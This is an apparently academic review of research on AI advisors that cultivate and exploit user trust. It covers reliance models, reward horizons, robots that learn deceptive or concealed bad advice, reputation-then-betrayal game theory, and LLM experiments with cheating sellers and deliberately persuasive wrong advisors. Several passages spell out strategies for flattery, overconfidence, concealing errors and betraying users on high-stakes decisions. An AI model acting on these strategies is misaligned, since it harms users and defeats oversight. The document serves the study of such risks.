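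On this reasoning, an AI advisor has the strongest incentive to cultivate trust and deference where users can't easily tell good advice from bad. Back pain is one such case, because results come late and a patient sees the result of only one treatment. If users do learn from the advisor's track record, it has other incentives, including one to be accurate for a while.

The simulated user also never notices the flattery and never leaves. A small chance of being caught would change the calculation considerably. In Oberman's example, one more cultivating message at a reliance of 0.3 returns 0.133, which is more than enough to justify sending it. Now suppose that one such message in a hundred strikes the user as manipulative and sends reliance back to zero. If the advisor gives only plain answers afterwards, the expected return drops to 0.075 and the message is no longer worth sending. The more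 reliance the advisor has built, the more it stands to lose.

How much the user is harmed depends on what the advisor recommends. In Oberman's example, the user would choose a hard but worthwhile task in every round if left alone, but both the plain answers and the cultivating messages direct them to an easier, worthless one. At a reliance of 0.474, they do the worthwhile task only 53 percent of the time, while their approval of the advisor has risen by almost half. An advisor that always recommended the worthwhile task would leave them no worse off at any level of reliance. Oberman still counts their reliance as a loss of power, because they could no longer resist if the advice changed.

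Oberman admits that treating reliance as a single number is a simplification. Trust can be specific to a topic, so the reliance an advisor builds with advice on exercise may be worth little when the question is about surgery.

### How later rewards reach earlier messages

Training can respond to these later gains only if the reward includes them. RLHF usually rewards each response on its own, which amounts to a discount factor of zero, far below 0.909. The reward therefore gives no incentive to sacrifice approval now for later gains.

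An advisor that gives little weight to future rewards may still favour flattery. The patience threshold exists only because cultivating reliance reduces the advisor's reward in the round when it happens. If that reduction, *c*, is zero, the threshold is zero too, and if users prefer a flattering answer to a plain one, the flattery is rewarded immediately. Any reliance it builds is then a side effect. Oberman's analysis matters for outputs that users like slightly less at the time but that bring more reward later.

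Many developers now train on whole conversations, so rewards from later turns can reinforce earlier messages. Suppose that an assistant's score is the sum of the user's approval over 20 turns, without discounting. An opening message that lowers approval by 0.1 in its own turn but raises it by 0.01 in each of the 19 later turns adds a net 0.09 to the total. Conversations that begin this way score slightly higher, and training makes every message in a high-scoring conversation more likely. The opening therefore becomes more common, even though the model need not represent the later turns or predict how the user will feel in them. In a five-turn conversation, the same opening would add only 0.04 in later turns, less than the 0.1 it loses, and training would discourage it.

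Differences this small are hard to detect. If conversation scores have a standard deviation of 1, it takes about a thousand conversations of each kind for a gap of 0.09 to be twice its standard error. A researcher with a few hundred transcripts might never see the opening become more common, even though a product trained on millions of conversations could learn it quickly.

An AI advisor gains from building reliance across conversations only if something links the later gains to the earlier conversation. Cursor's reward, as Jain describes it, scores each suggestion on its own acceptance, so a suggestion gets no credit for making the programmer more willing to accept the next one. A reward for return visits, like the one in the mental-health chatbot Ash, provides a link because it credits a conversation with something the user does afterwards. Product tests can also provide one. If a developer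 tests two versions for a month on separate groups of users and keeps the one with the higher acceptance rate, a version that gradually makes its users more compliant has an advantage by the fourth week, even if the developer trained both versions on single suggestions.

Oberman names *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, a 2020 paper by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, as a direct precursor of the model. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a news recommender that favours sensational headlines may drive away readers who dislike them. Its click rate then rises because its audience has changed, though it is no better at finding stories for any given reader. The incentive to do this can stay hidden because nobody has to write it into the reward. An advisor that makes its users more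 deferential is similar, except that the users stay and respond differently.

Oberman uses one discount factor to represent the advisor's memory, the length of the relationship and the horizon of its reward. In a trained system, these can differ. An assistant with permanent memory and daily users has ample opportunity to build reliance, but if its developer trained it only on single answers, training never favoured giving up immediate reward to do so. Training on long simulated conversations can teach an assistant to cultivate reliance, and the habit can then appear in brief exchanges where it brings the assistant no benefit. To know whether the threshold applies, a developer has to look at how training assigned rewards as well as how people use the product.

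### Robots that plan around trust

Some robotics researchers have included human trust in the robot's planning problem, which makes the incentive to build trust easy to inspect. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites in a town. At each site, the robot scans for threats and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear, which takes time to put on but reduces the risk of injury. The robot plans its recommendations to get the best overall result for the mission, using a model in which trust rises when its advice matches what the site contains and falls when it doesn't. A failure affects trust twice as much as a success.

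The robot's best plan depended on what people do when they distrust it. In one version of the simulation, a distrustful person ignores the robot and decides using earlier intelligence reports. The robot then gave straightforward advice and did better when trust was high, because its sensors were more accurate than the reports. When the researchers had it plan as if the reports were right, low trust became more valuable than high trust. The clinic's full-outcome reward works the same way.

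In the other version, a distrustful person does the opposite of whatever the robot recommends. Someone who reliably does the opposite is as easy to steer as someone who reliably obeys, since the robot can recommend the wrong thing. When trust was near the middle, the best plan was to give bad advice on purpose to lower it. Trust also fell faster than it rose, because failures count double. A planner whose reward depends on the outcome may therefore benefit from a person's predictability rather than from trust itself. In Oberman's model, people are predictable only when their reliance is high.

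Guo and colleagues proposed to correct this by giving the robot a bonus whenever it gains trust. The bonus was largest at the first site and shrank to almost nothing by the last. They ran each condition 10,000 times. In one set of conditions, the robot was accurate and the person did the opposite of its advice when they distrusted it. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus hardly changed the average mission score, from −798 to −801, and trust ended at 0.63 instead of 0.60. When trust started at 0.33, the score worsened from −768 to −833 and final trust rose from 0.22 to 0.35. The bonus did help in one low-trust condition, where the robot wrongly assumed that people would do the opposite of its advice when they actually ignored it.

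Rewarding an advisor for gaining trust creates the same incentive that makes cultivation profitable in Oberman's model. The reward does no harm in this simulation because the robot receives the bonus only when its recommendation matches the actual threat, so it can earn the bonus only by being right. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their model of trust centres on ability and leaves out other things people respond to, such as a sense that the other party means well. If a developer measured trust with a questionnaire and gave the same bonus, a reassuring manner would earn it too. Guo and colleagues also cite an experiment with human participants by Chen and colleagues, in which purely maximizing trust did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

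*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulates the card game Cheat, in which players discard cards face down and may lie about them. A robot that secretly knows whether the opponent is lying advises its human teammate on whether to challenge. The researchers recorded 8,000 simulated games with random advice and trained the robot on them by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed record without further play. With a reward based only on the number of cards each side held, the robot learned to advise distrustful teammates to do the opposite of what would increase its reward.

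The teammate can discover this trick only if the opponent is lying. In that case, the robot advises against a challenge, the distrustful teammate challenges anyway, and the teammate sees from the revealed cards that the advice was bad. If the opponent is honest, the robot recommends a challenge, the teammate declines, and the cards stay face down.

When its reward was based on cards alone, the robot successfully used the trick 3,484 times when it could be exposed and 454 times when it could not. After the researchers added a reward for trust that applied when trust was low, exposable uses fell to 192 and undetectable ones rose to 1,468. These are counts, not rates, and the two robots may have met different numbers of distrustful teammates, but the shift is large. Deception fell by more than half overall, and most of what remained was undetectable. Yu and colleagues regard this as a good balance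 between trust and performance. For an advisor it is a warning, because a reward for being trusted penalizes bad advice only when the person finds out.

With distrustful teammates, the trust reward also reduced the share of correct decisions about challenging from 73 to 42 percent, below the 53 percent that random advice achieved. No people took part in this experiment or in Guo and colleagues' simulations, and both sets of findings about reverse psychology depend on people tending to do the opposite of advice they distrust. The finding about concealment requires only that trust falls when people see bad advice fail and stays the same when they don't.

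### Buying credibility

An advisor can also gain influence without changing its advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) includes a model in which the recommendation is fixed and the advisor decides whether to pay for more credibility, perhaps through a certification, a third-party endorsement or a feature that explains the advice. The decision-maker averages the recommendation with their own prior estimate, giving more weight to whichever they believe is more precise. Credibility is the weight that the recommendation receives.

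Suppose a patient expects to need 10 weeks of physiotherapy, and the advisor recommends 20, which is also the number it wants the patient to complete. If the patient gives both figures equal weight, they settle on 15. In the model, the advisor's loss is the squared distance from its target, here 5², or 25. If a certificate raises the weight on the recommendation to three quarters, the patient settles on 17.5 weeks and the loss drops to 6.25. The advisor therefore gains from the certificate as long as obtaining it adds less than 18.75 to its loss. This holds for a single decision, even if the advisor gives no weight to future ones. If the certificate had the same effect on ten such decisions, and later ones counted fully, it would be worth ten times as much.

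The weights in the example are realistic. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people forecast demand for city services, see a recommendation, and then revise their forecasts. When the only advice came from a source labelled as the city's AI system, participants gave it a weight of about 0.65 in their final forecasts, with a 95 percent interval from 0.42 to 0.79. When they also saw advice labelled as coming from a personal AI assistant, the weight on the city's system was 0.37. Participants kept about a third of the weight on their own first estimate.

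A second source of advice can make an advisor's credibility more or less valuable. If patients already agree with the advisor but a personal assistant recommends something else, the advisor needs credibility only with those who consult the assistant, so its incentive to build credibility grows as more patients do. If the assistant's advice and the patients' own estimates would together lead to the advisor's target, the advisor needs to persuade only those who don't consult the assistant, so the incentive shrinks as more patients consult it.

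Extra credibility can also make advice more candid, because in this model advisors have more reason to exaggerate when people discount their advice. If an advisor is free to change its recommendation, wants a patient to move from 10 weeks to 20, and knows the patient will meet it halfway, it can get that result by recommending 30 weeks. If the patient gives the recommendation a weight of three quarters, the advisor only needs to recommend about 23.

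In the model, the advisor's target can be the truth or an institution's own objective, and the price worth paying for a certificate is the same either way. A clinic that wants the patient to recover and one that wants to sell more sessions would pay equally for the certificate if both were aiming at 20 weeks. The calculation also doesn't depend on how the certificate raises the weight patients give the advice. An audit that tested the advisor's recommendations against patients' recoveries and a badge that anyone can buy are worth the same if patients find them equally convincing.

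## Reputations built on accurate advice and later exploited

Many real people learn from results, unlike the user in Oberman's model or a patient who finds a purchased badge as convincing as an audit. They remember whether the last recommendation worked and are more likely to follow the next one if it did. An advisor that gains from their deference therefore has a reason to be accurate, even if it also gains from their mistakes.

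Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. That person can judge reliability only from conduct, so an advisor becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also describes when an advisor gains by exploiting that reputation. He was writing about people, but the argument applies to any advisor that collects the gains and has a user who learns from results.

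### The stake at which betrayal pays

An example simpler than Sobel's models shows how this works. A saver consults an investment assistant many times. Nine in ten consultations concern routine decisions, such as which savings account to open, and have a stake of 1. One in ten concerns a major decision, such as where to put a pension, and has a stake of 10. The saver gains the stake if she follows good advice, loses it if she follows bad advice, and neither gains nor loses if she ignores the advice.

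A user thinks there is an 80 percent chance that her AI assistant is faithful and always gives her the right answer. Otherwise it is conflicted, which means it also knows the right answer but gains whatever she loses, perhaps because its owner sells the bad investments. She sees how every decision turns out, and after one bad recommendation she never uses the assistant again.

A conflicted assistant can therefore betray her only once, and it has to choose when. Suppose its discount factor is 0.95 per consultation. Betraying her on a routine question earns 1 and ends the relationship. The alternative is to answer correctly and wait for a major question. Let *X* be the present value of waiting. The next consultation is major with probability 0.1, and the assistant then collects 10. Otherwise it is back where it started. So

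*X* = 0.95 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9*X*),

which gives *X* = 6.55. Any stake below 6.55 is worth less than the chance to betray her later, and any stake above it is worth taking at once. The best policy for the conflicted assistant is to answer every routine question correctly and give bad advice on the first major one.

The saver can understand all this and still follow the advice, because on a major question it gives her an 80 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 20 percent chance of losing 10, an average gain of 6. If the assistant turns out to be conflicted, she will have received an average of nine good routine answers, worth 9 in total, before she loses 10.

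### What a perfect record can show

The saver's confidence should rise after a right answer only if a conflicted assistant might have given a wrong one. Let *p* be her current probability that the assistant is faithful, and *h* the chance that a conflicted one would have answered correctly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, makes her new probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*).

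In the example, a conflicted assistant answers every routine question correctly, so *h* is 1 and her probability that the assistant is faithful stays at 80 percent, however many routine answers she receives. If she wrongly assumes that conflicted assistants cheat at random on one question in ten, *h* is 0.9 for each answer, and thirty of the same correct answers make her 99 percent sure that the assistant is faithful.

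An honest advisor and one that plans to exploit trust later can both have a perfect record. The record is good evidence of competence, since an incompetent advisor would have made mistakes, but it may be no evidence of what the advisor will do when the stakes change. It is hard to say whether deference to the second kind of advisor is earned, because its record is real but it is about to become less reliable.

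The saver learns far more from one correct answer to a major question than from thirty correct answers to routine ones. A conflicted assistant would have betrayed her on the major question, so *h* is 0 and her probability that the assistant is not conflicted rises to 100 percent. That inference holds only if the assistant had no larger opportunity to wait for. If she might later ask it to manage an inheritance of 100, a conflicted assistant could have good reason to answer the pension question correctly.

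Training could favour the same pattern in an AI system. Suppose a developer scores an assistant by the commission it brings in over each customer's whole relationship with the company. An assistant that is accurate about savings accounts and slanted about pensions would score higher than one that is slanted about everything and loses its customers early. It is less certain that training would find that policy, because major decisions are rare in the example, and an assistant that rarely handles them during training has few chances to learn to treat them differently.

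### Stakes, second opinions and visible results

The conflicted assistant waits only because much larger stakes are coming. If major questions had a stake of *M* instead of 10, waiting would be worth 0.655*M*, which is more than the 1 available immediately only if *M* is above about 1.5. When *M* is lower, the conflicted assistant does best to cheat on the first question. The saver then loses 1 and learns that the assistant is conflicted. A correct first answer is therefore enough to show that an assistant is faithful.

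A user can sometimes limit how much she risks on any one piece of advice. If the saver moves her pension in ten equal instalments and sees how each one turns out before making the next, a conflicted assistant can take only a tenth of it before she can stop. A patient deciding on surgery can't split the decision this way.

A second advisor has a similar effect. Suppose the saver takes each major recommendation to someone independent who spots 90 percent of the bad ones. Waiting for a major question is then worth only 0.655 to the conflicted assistant, so it does better to cheat right away over something small. If the second advisor catches only half of the bad recommendations, waiting is worth about 3.3, and the assistant still waits. The second advisor also has to be actually independent, because two assistants from companies that sell the same investments might recommend the same bad one.

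Betrayal ends the relationship only if the user finds out. If the saver recognized only half of her major losses as the result of bad advice, the value of waiting would rise from 6.55 to about 9.7, because the conflicted assistant could often betray her again. Back-pain patients are even worse off because they see the result of only one treatment.

Sobel also concludes, more encouragingly, that the value of a reputation can support long-term arrangements without binding contracts, since even an advisor with bad motives has reason to do good work for most of the relationship. In the example, the saver gets nine good answers from an assistant that profits from her losses. The arrangement is fragile when one decision matters more than all the others combined.

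### Distorting advice in order to be believed

Sobel assumed that the well-meaning advisor tells the truth. Morris's (1997) working paper on political correctness drops that assumption. A good advisor in his model cares only about the decision-maker's welfare, now and in the future. A bad one is just as well informed but always pushes in one direction. The decision-maker can't tell which kind of advisor they have, but learns after each decision what the right choice would have been.

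Suppose a financial advisor might be trying to offload a particular fund. The fund is a good investment half the time, a good advisor's information about it is right 80 percent of the time, and a bad advisor always recommends it. The client starts out 80 percent sure that the advisor is good. If the advisor recommends the fund and it does well, the client's confidence falls to 76 percent even though the advice was right, because a good advisor would have recommended it in only 80 percent of such cases and a bad one in all of them. If the fund does badly, confidence falls to 44 percent. Advising against the fund would have raised the client's confidence, because a bad advisor never does so.

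Morris's bad advisor is subtler than this one and sometimes advises against the fund to protect its own reputation. Even so, recommending the fund, as a biased advisor would, lowers an advisor's credibility however the investment turns out. A good advisor who expects to have something important to say next year may therefore keep quiet about a good investment today, cultivating trust for the client's own sake.

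The good advisor's behaviour depends on how much the current decision matters. If it matters enough, Morris finds an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone) in which the good advisor always tells the truth. If it matters little enough, the advice conveys no information in any equilibrium. The conflicted assistant does nearly the reverse, telling the truth about small things and lying about large ones. In both cases, an advisor's conduct on minor questions is a poor guide to its conduct on major ones.

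Morris finds that the distortion depends on what kind of bad advisor people fear. If they fear one whose interests are opposed to theirs, with no consistent slant, a good advisor gains credibility by telling the truth. If they fear an honest but incompetent one, a good advisor has a reason to lie only when its information is very surprising. For example, an investment advisor might hear something promising about a crazy-sounding scheme. Less competent advisors hear good things about such schemes more often, so passing on the tip could make the client discount the advisor's more conventional advice later.

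Users of an AI advisor might be suspicious of the company behind it. Suppose patients know that the clinic earns more from surgery. An advisor that serves them well could then avoid recommending surgery in marginal cases so that they believe it in serious ones. Rewarding the advisor for full outcomes over many consultations would not prevent this, because the advisor would have the same objective as Morris's good advisor, and a misleading answer now may serve that objective.

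### Advisors who want to look competent

Some advisors have no stake in what the user decides and only want to seem well informed. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that honesty is usually not the best way for such an advisor to look accurate, even when the audience later learns the truth and revises its opinion of the advisor.

The simplest case has two possible states of the world and an expert who receives a hint about which is true. Suppose hints are right 70 percent of the time on average, and physiotherapy works for 80 percent of patients with a certain kind of back pain. If an expert gets a hint that it won't work for a particular patient, the chance that it will work falls to 63 percent. Predicting success is still more likely to make the expert look right, so an expert who cares only about reputation predicts success and keeps the hint private. The patient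 would be better informed if told that the chance was 63 percent rather than 80.

The expert reports hints of this quality honestly only if the initial chance of success is between 30 and 70 percent. Outside that range, the expert tells audiences what they already expect. These are often the cases in which a contrary hint would be most useful.

A companion article, *Professional advice* (2006), extends the analysis to evidence that can point weakly or strongly in either direction. If the audience took reports at face value, an expert with strong evidence would often prefer to report something milder, because a strong claim that proves wrong damages a reputation more than one that proves right improves it. When the audience already leans heavily one way, the expert prefers to lean further that way than the evidence supports. An audience that understands this can't take the stated strength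 literally, so in equilibrium the expert can send at most two distinct messages. The expert can convey the direction of a view but not its strength, and if the audience's expectation is concentrated enough, can convey nothing.

Asking more experts helps less than one would hope. When experts answer the same question in turn, each hearing the earlier answers, their shared belief grows firmer until later experts simply agree with it, even though the question is still open. A saver who wants an independent second opinion should therefore not tell the second advisor what the first one said.

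These results hold only when the expert's reward is the audience's opinion of its ability. A developer can avoid them by scoring stated probabilities directly, as Turtel and colleagues did with their forecasting model. Users instead form an impression of how knowledgeable an advisor seems, and a reward based on that impression restores the incentive.

Ottaviani and Sørensen find that concern for reputation can also lead experts to exaggerate, if they know how good they are and the audience expects an honest report of their overall judgement instead of their raw evidence. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether an advisor who cares about reputation will sound too cautious or too sure.

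### How people manage their credibility

In experiments, people who compete to be believed tend to sound too sure. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017) had participants advise a client looking for a reward in a black or a white urn. Each round, the client first chose which of two advisers to follow. Both advisers then saw, for half a second, a grid of black and white squares whose proportions gave the odds of the reward being in each urn. Each adviser named an urn and gave a confidence level from 1 to 5, and the client opened the urn the chosen adviser named.

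The client committed to an adviser before hearing any advice, so the adviser's stated confidence could not change the current decision. It could only affect whom the client chose next, which made overstating it a way to gain future influence.

The researchers tested 58 people online, 29 in a laboratory and 32 in a brain scanner, with computer programs playing the client and the rival adviser. Participants claimed more confidence than the grid justified, by an average of 1.56 standard deviations. They overstated more when the client had ignored them than when the client had chosen them, by 0.28 standard deviations. The average overstatement may partly reflect a coarse scale and a brief look at the grid. The difference between rounds is smaller but better evidence of strategy, because it compares the same people under the same conditions.

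The tendency to sound more confident when ignored and more cautious when chosen fits a theory of influence by Bayarri and DeGroot, which Hertz and colleagues set out to test. If clients reward confidence that proves justified and punish confidence that doesn't, an adviser whom nobody follows has little to lose by sounding sure, while one whom the client already follows should be careful. Payment can't explain the whole pattern, since only the online group earned a bonus for being chosen. But about a third of participants became more confident when chosen. This was more common among people who scored higher on a questionnaire about fear of negative evaluation, though the correlation was only 0.25.

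Participants overstated their confidence most when they had been doing better than their rival but the client was ignoring them. The same pattern appeared when 16 groups of three people played all the roles. A client in this game who learned to distrust very confident advice would therefore sometimes have rejected the better adviser.

Zaatri, Aderka and Hertz (2022), in *Blend in or stand out*, repeated the experiment online with 65 participants and 70 rounds, instead of the 130 rounds in the longer earlier versions. Participants again overstated less when the client chose them. The effect was small in any single round (standardized coefficient −0.08) and weaker among people with more social anxiety. The replication shares an author and much of its design with the original, so it shows that the effect recurs in this task but not that it extends to professional advice.

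*Fool Me Once* (2020), by Cooper, Hamman and Weber, reports a laboratory study of leadership with 690 participants that found restraint, unlike the exaggeration Hertz and colleagues found. Each group had five investors and one advisor. Each investor could keep 7 points or invest. Investing earned a number of points equal to the number of people investing plus the quality of the project, a random whole number from 0 to 5. Only the advisor received an estimate of the quality, which was right 80 percent of the time in most conditions, and the advisor then recommended investing or not.

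The payments put the advisor in conflict with the group. Unless quality was 0, the advisor earned 10 points if everyone invested and 2 otherwise. At a quality of 1, full investment earned the advisor 10 points, while each investor lost one. At a quality of 2, the investors broke even. Everyone saw the actual quality after each round, so bad advice was easy to spot.

Over 20 rounds, only 12 of the 84 advisors in the main conditions consistently recommended investing whenever their estimate was above 0, the most profitable rule for any single round. Another 24 also held back when the estimate was 1, and 20 held back until it was at least 3. The remaining 28 followed no consistent rule. Among groups that had invested little before advice began, advisors who followed the second rule were more than twice as likely as any other type to earn above the median. The advisors were not assigned these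 rules, so luck or skill might explain part of the difference.

Stronger evidence comes from a condition in which a computer always applied the self-serving rule. Investors earned less than they did with human advisors, and the advisor's earnings were no higher. When advisors moved to a new group that could see their history, investors there were less likely to follow those who had given more bad advice.

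Cooper and colleagues thus give a laboratory example of Sobel's claim that reputation can make conflicted advisors give better advice. Advisors were sometimes too cautious, as in Morris's model. They often declined to recommend projects that would have been profitable for the group if enough people had joined, since a failed recommendation would have damaged their credibility. Sobel's warning also appears in the theory behind the experiment. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in the kind of equilibrium they study, advisors can't keep up this restraint through the final round, because they no longer have a reputation to protect.

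### Language models in assigned roles

Language models show some of the same behaviour in games. In the studies that follow, researchers assigned the models their roles, and other programs played the buyers, teammates and users. Because no real users took part, the studies show what models can do when a game rewards exploiting trust, but provide little evidence of how often deployed assistants do it.

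Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, built a simulated online market where GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, played every seller and buyer. Sellers knew the true quality of their goods. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's ratings, which appeared only after a delay. A seller who advertised accurately made 4 on a high-quality item and 1 on a low-quality item. Advertising a low-quality item as high-quality raised the seller's profit to 6, and the buyer lost 4.

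Before the sellers acted, the researchers asked them about their plans. Every seller planned to exploit the end of the market, when bad ratings would no longer matter. In 43 percent of cases, the answers showed a plan to exploit the opening rounds, before any ratings were visible, and in 16 percent a plan to exploit the delay in later ratings. In 23 percent, they showed a plan to be honest on small sales and cheat on large ones. Researchers on reputation systems call this value imbalance, and it is the closest match to Sobel's advisor.

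The sellers' transactions are stronger evidence than their plans, and in an average run about 46 of 357 involved falsely advertised goods. People also exploit their reputations before leaving a market. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, who found that sellers' negative feedback rose by 44 percent before they left the site.

The researchers then let sellers back a claim with a deposit of 8, which they lost if a buyer proved the claim false. The deposit turned a profit of 6 from cheating on such a claim into a loss of 2, and false sales fell to 14 out of 462. Deposits deter cheating even in the last round, when reputation doesn't. The amount of cheating also depended heavily on the setting. When sellers could message one another and faced simulated financial pressure, false sales averaged only 7 to 10 per run without deposits. In a simulated price war, deposits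 hardly reduced false sales.

*The Resistance: Avalon* is a board game in which a minority of players, the saboteurs, secretly work against the rest. Players choose teams for missions, and a saboteur on a team can make the mission fail or let it succeed. The majority needs three successes, so a saboteur who lets a mission succeed brings the majority closer to that total in exchange for looking trustworthy. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), Ellawela had copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025, play 188 games and varied how much the model reasoned before acting.

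Saboteurs let early missions pass in 9 of 12 games (75 percent) at medium or high reasoning effort and in 27 of 76 games (36 percent) at low effort. The low-effort games came from other parts of the study, some of which gave players no memory of earlier games. In the six low-effort games that matched the medium- and high-effort games, saboteurs never let early missions pass. They did so in five of six games at medium effort and four of six at high effort, so the behavior did not increase steadily with more reasoning. The samples are small, but the difference between low effort and the rest is hard to attribute to chance alone.

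The saboteurs' motive is less clear than their behaviour. Their prompts told them to deceive and to appear trustworthy, so building trust was part of their instructions. Some may also have avoided early sabotage to escape detection rather than to prepare a later betrayal, because the first team in a five-player game has only two members and a failure makes both of them suspects.

Reputation affected who was chosen for teams in a run of 50 games with the same five players. From the 21st game on, the two players whom the others had described most favourably joined 150 approved teams, against 103 for the two described least favourably. Roles changed at random from game to game, so a good reputation was weak evidence of which side a player was on. One player warned the others that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player had drawn a saboteur's role this time.

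*The Confidence Game* (2026) studies a situation closer to advising. A language model answers public multiple-choice mathematics problems and states its confidence, which determines whether the user relies on the model. The study measures how far the model distorts its stated confidence. The user is simulated by applying Bayes' rule exactly, which makes the distortion easier to measure but leaves out people like those in Hertz and colleagues' study, who respond to confidence in less orderly ways.

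Identifying an untrustworthy party may not be enough to avoid being harmed by it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language models representing several organizations played a series of negotiation games with a hidden adversary among them. Models that kept a record of the others' conduct identified the adversary within a few games. But they did not do significantly better than models that kept no record unless the researchers also gave them guidance on how to use what they had learned.

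## How deference grows without better advice

People can also recognize that an advisor is untrustworthy and still follow its advice. In one experiment, an AI assistant was wrong four times in a row. Participants rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, but 61 percent of them had switched from their own answer to its recommendation on the question right after those errors.

An AI advisor can gain deference in several ways without improving its advice. It can sound surer than the evidence allows, flatter people or agree with them, or give answers that look too complete to need checking. People can also come to depend on it as their own skills and other sources of advice fall out of use. All of this works better when people never learn how earlier advice turned out, and the evidence from people is clearest on that point.

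### What changes when people see the results

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on how people respond to an advisor's record. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. They got about half the questions right and rated their confidence in each answer.

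Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, by text message and for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was a language model from OpenAI, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, instructed it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false claims. It built a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

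Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback. This table shows how many switched to the advisor's answer on the last question:

| Experiment | People advised by AI | Last question | Feedback | Advisor right on first four | Right on two | Wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Answer they were least sure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
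| 2 | 128 | Answer they were least sure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Correct answer they were surest of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | Correct answer they were surest of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | 140 | An answer they were very sure of | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The third experiment is the strictest test of feedback, because the researchers chose at random who received it and used a question that each participant had answered correctly and was, on average, 95 percent sure about. The advisor then argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67 percent of people switched to that answer if the advisor's first four answers had been right, and 21 percent did if those four had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of about 50.

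Feedback therefore protected people from an advisor with a bad record but made them more vulnerable to one with a good record. Two thirds of those who had seen the advisor be right four times gave up a correct answer they were nearly certain of. They were like the saver whose assistant answers every routine question correctly and then misleads her about her pension.

People without feedback did notice some errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, which were about questions people felt sure of, the advisor that was always wrong won 53 percent of the disagreements, while the advisor that was always right won 83 percent. Participants also thought the accurate advisor had made fewer errors, yet the two were almost equally persuasive on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude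 that the advisor was unreliable.

Feedback showed participants the advisor's errors but not their cause. They rated the advisor that had been wrong four times about as likely to have made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to be following instructions to mislead them (5.9). A user who mistakes a conflicted advisor for a careless one may keep trusting it on questions that seem too easy to get wrong.

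Earlier experiments with human advisors found that people can sometimes learn how good an advisor is without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite one by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which advisors estimated the dates of historical events. An advisor who dated the US Constitution to 1450 would be obviously unreliable. Advice that chooses between two answers, such as a recommendation for or against surgery, offers no such clue.

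The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university, and none of the four paid people for right answers or lasted more than one session. Feedback was either complete or absent, whereas a back-pain patient gets only a little, which comes late and is hard to interpret. The researchers instructed the advisor to persuade, so the experiments show how people respond to such an advisor but not how often they would meet one.

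### Reliance from the first conversation

Much of this reliance existed before the advisor had any track record. In the fourth experiment, all 263 people received feedback, and another participant advised some of them, with the same instructions to persuade as the AI. When the advisor disagreed with someone in the first conversation, the AI persuaded them 83 percent of the time and the human 50 percent. The instructions called both simply "an advisor", though 94 percent of the people who talked to the AI guessed that it was an AI.

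In the first experiment, the accurate advisor won 80 percent of disagreements in the first conversation and 95 percent in the fourth. The inaccurate advisor's share fell from 56 to 35 percent. Without feedback, these shares did not change systematically. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained".

Their own results suggest, however, that a good record people can confirm does add reliance when they start out sure of their own answer. The accurate advisor in the third experiment persuaded 67 percent of people with feedback and only 38 percent without it. In an exploratory comparison in the fourth experiment, the AI's success rate was 74 percent in a first conversation and 90 percent after four right answers.

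Reliance starts at zero in the main example of Oberman's model, but high initial reliance changes the advisor's incentive. If reliance starts at 0.8 and the discount factor is 0.95, one more cultivating message returns 0.19 × 0.2, or 0.038, well below its cost of 0.1, so the advisor does best by never cultivating. The 0.8 is only illustrative, because the share of people who switch answers in a laboratory is not the share of someone's everyday decisions that follow advice.

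A visible error that cuts reliance from 0.8 to 0.6 would still lower approval by 0.2 in every later round, for a total loss of 3.8 points. Trying to win that reliance back would not help the advisor, because a cultivating message at 0.6 returns only 0.076 points and uses up 0.1. The advisor would therefore gain by giving up anything less than 3.8 points, 38 times what a cultivating message uses, to hide the error. An advisor whom people trust from the start has little reason to cultivate more trust and a strong reason not to admit mistakes.

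### Sounding surer than the evidence allows

People who can't check an advisor's accuracy may go by how sure it sounds. Suppose a patient acts only on advice that comes with at least 80 percent confidence. An advisor that is right 70 percent of the time will persuade her if it claims 90 percent confidence, but not if it reports 70. In Hertz and colleagues' urn game, advisors exaggerated their confidence more when the client had been ignoring them.

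*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that people generally follow confident advice more readily. Its own experiment suggests that an AI system's verdict can sway people even with little support. In the experiment, 300 people rated health-related statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true), and could revise their ratings after seeing a simulated fact-checking system's assessment. In one condition, the system's assessment was only that the statement was likely to be true or false, based on "the data collected by the system", and it was wrong half the time. More than half of people still moved their rating towards the verdict.

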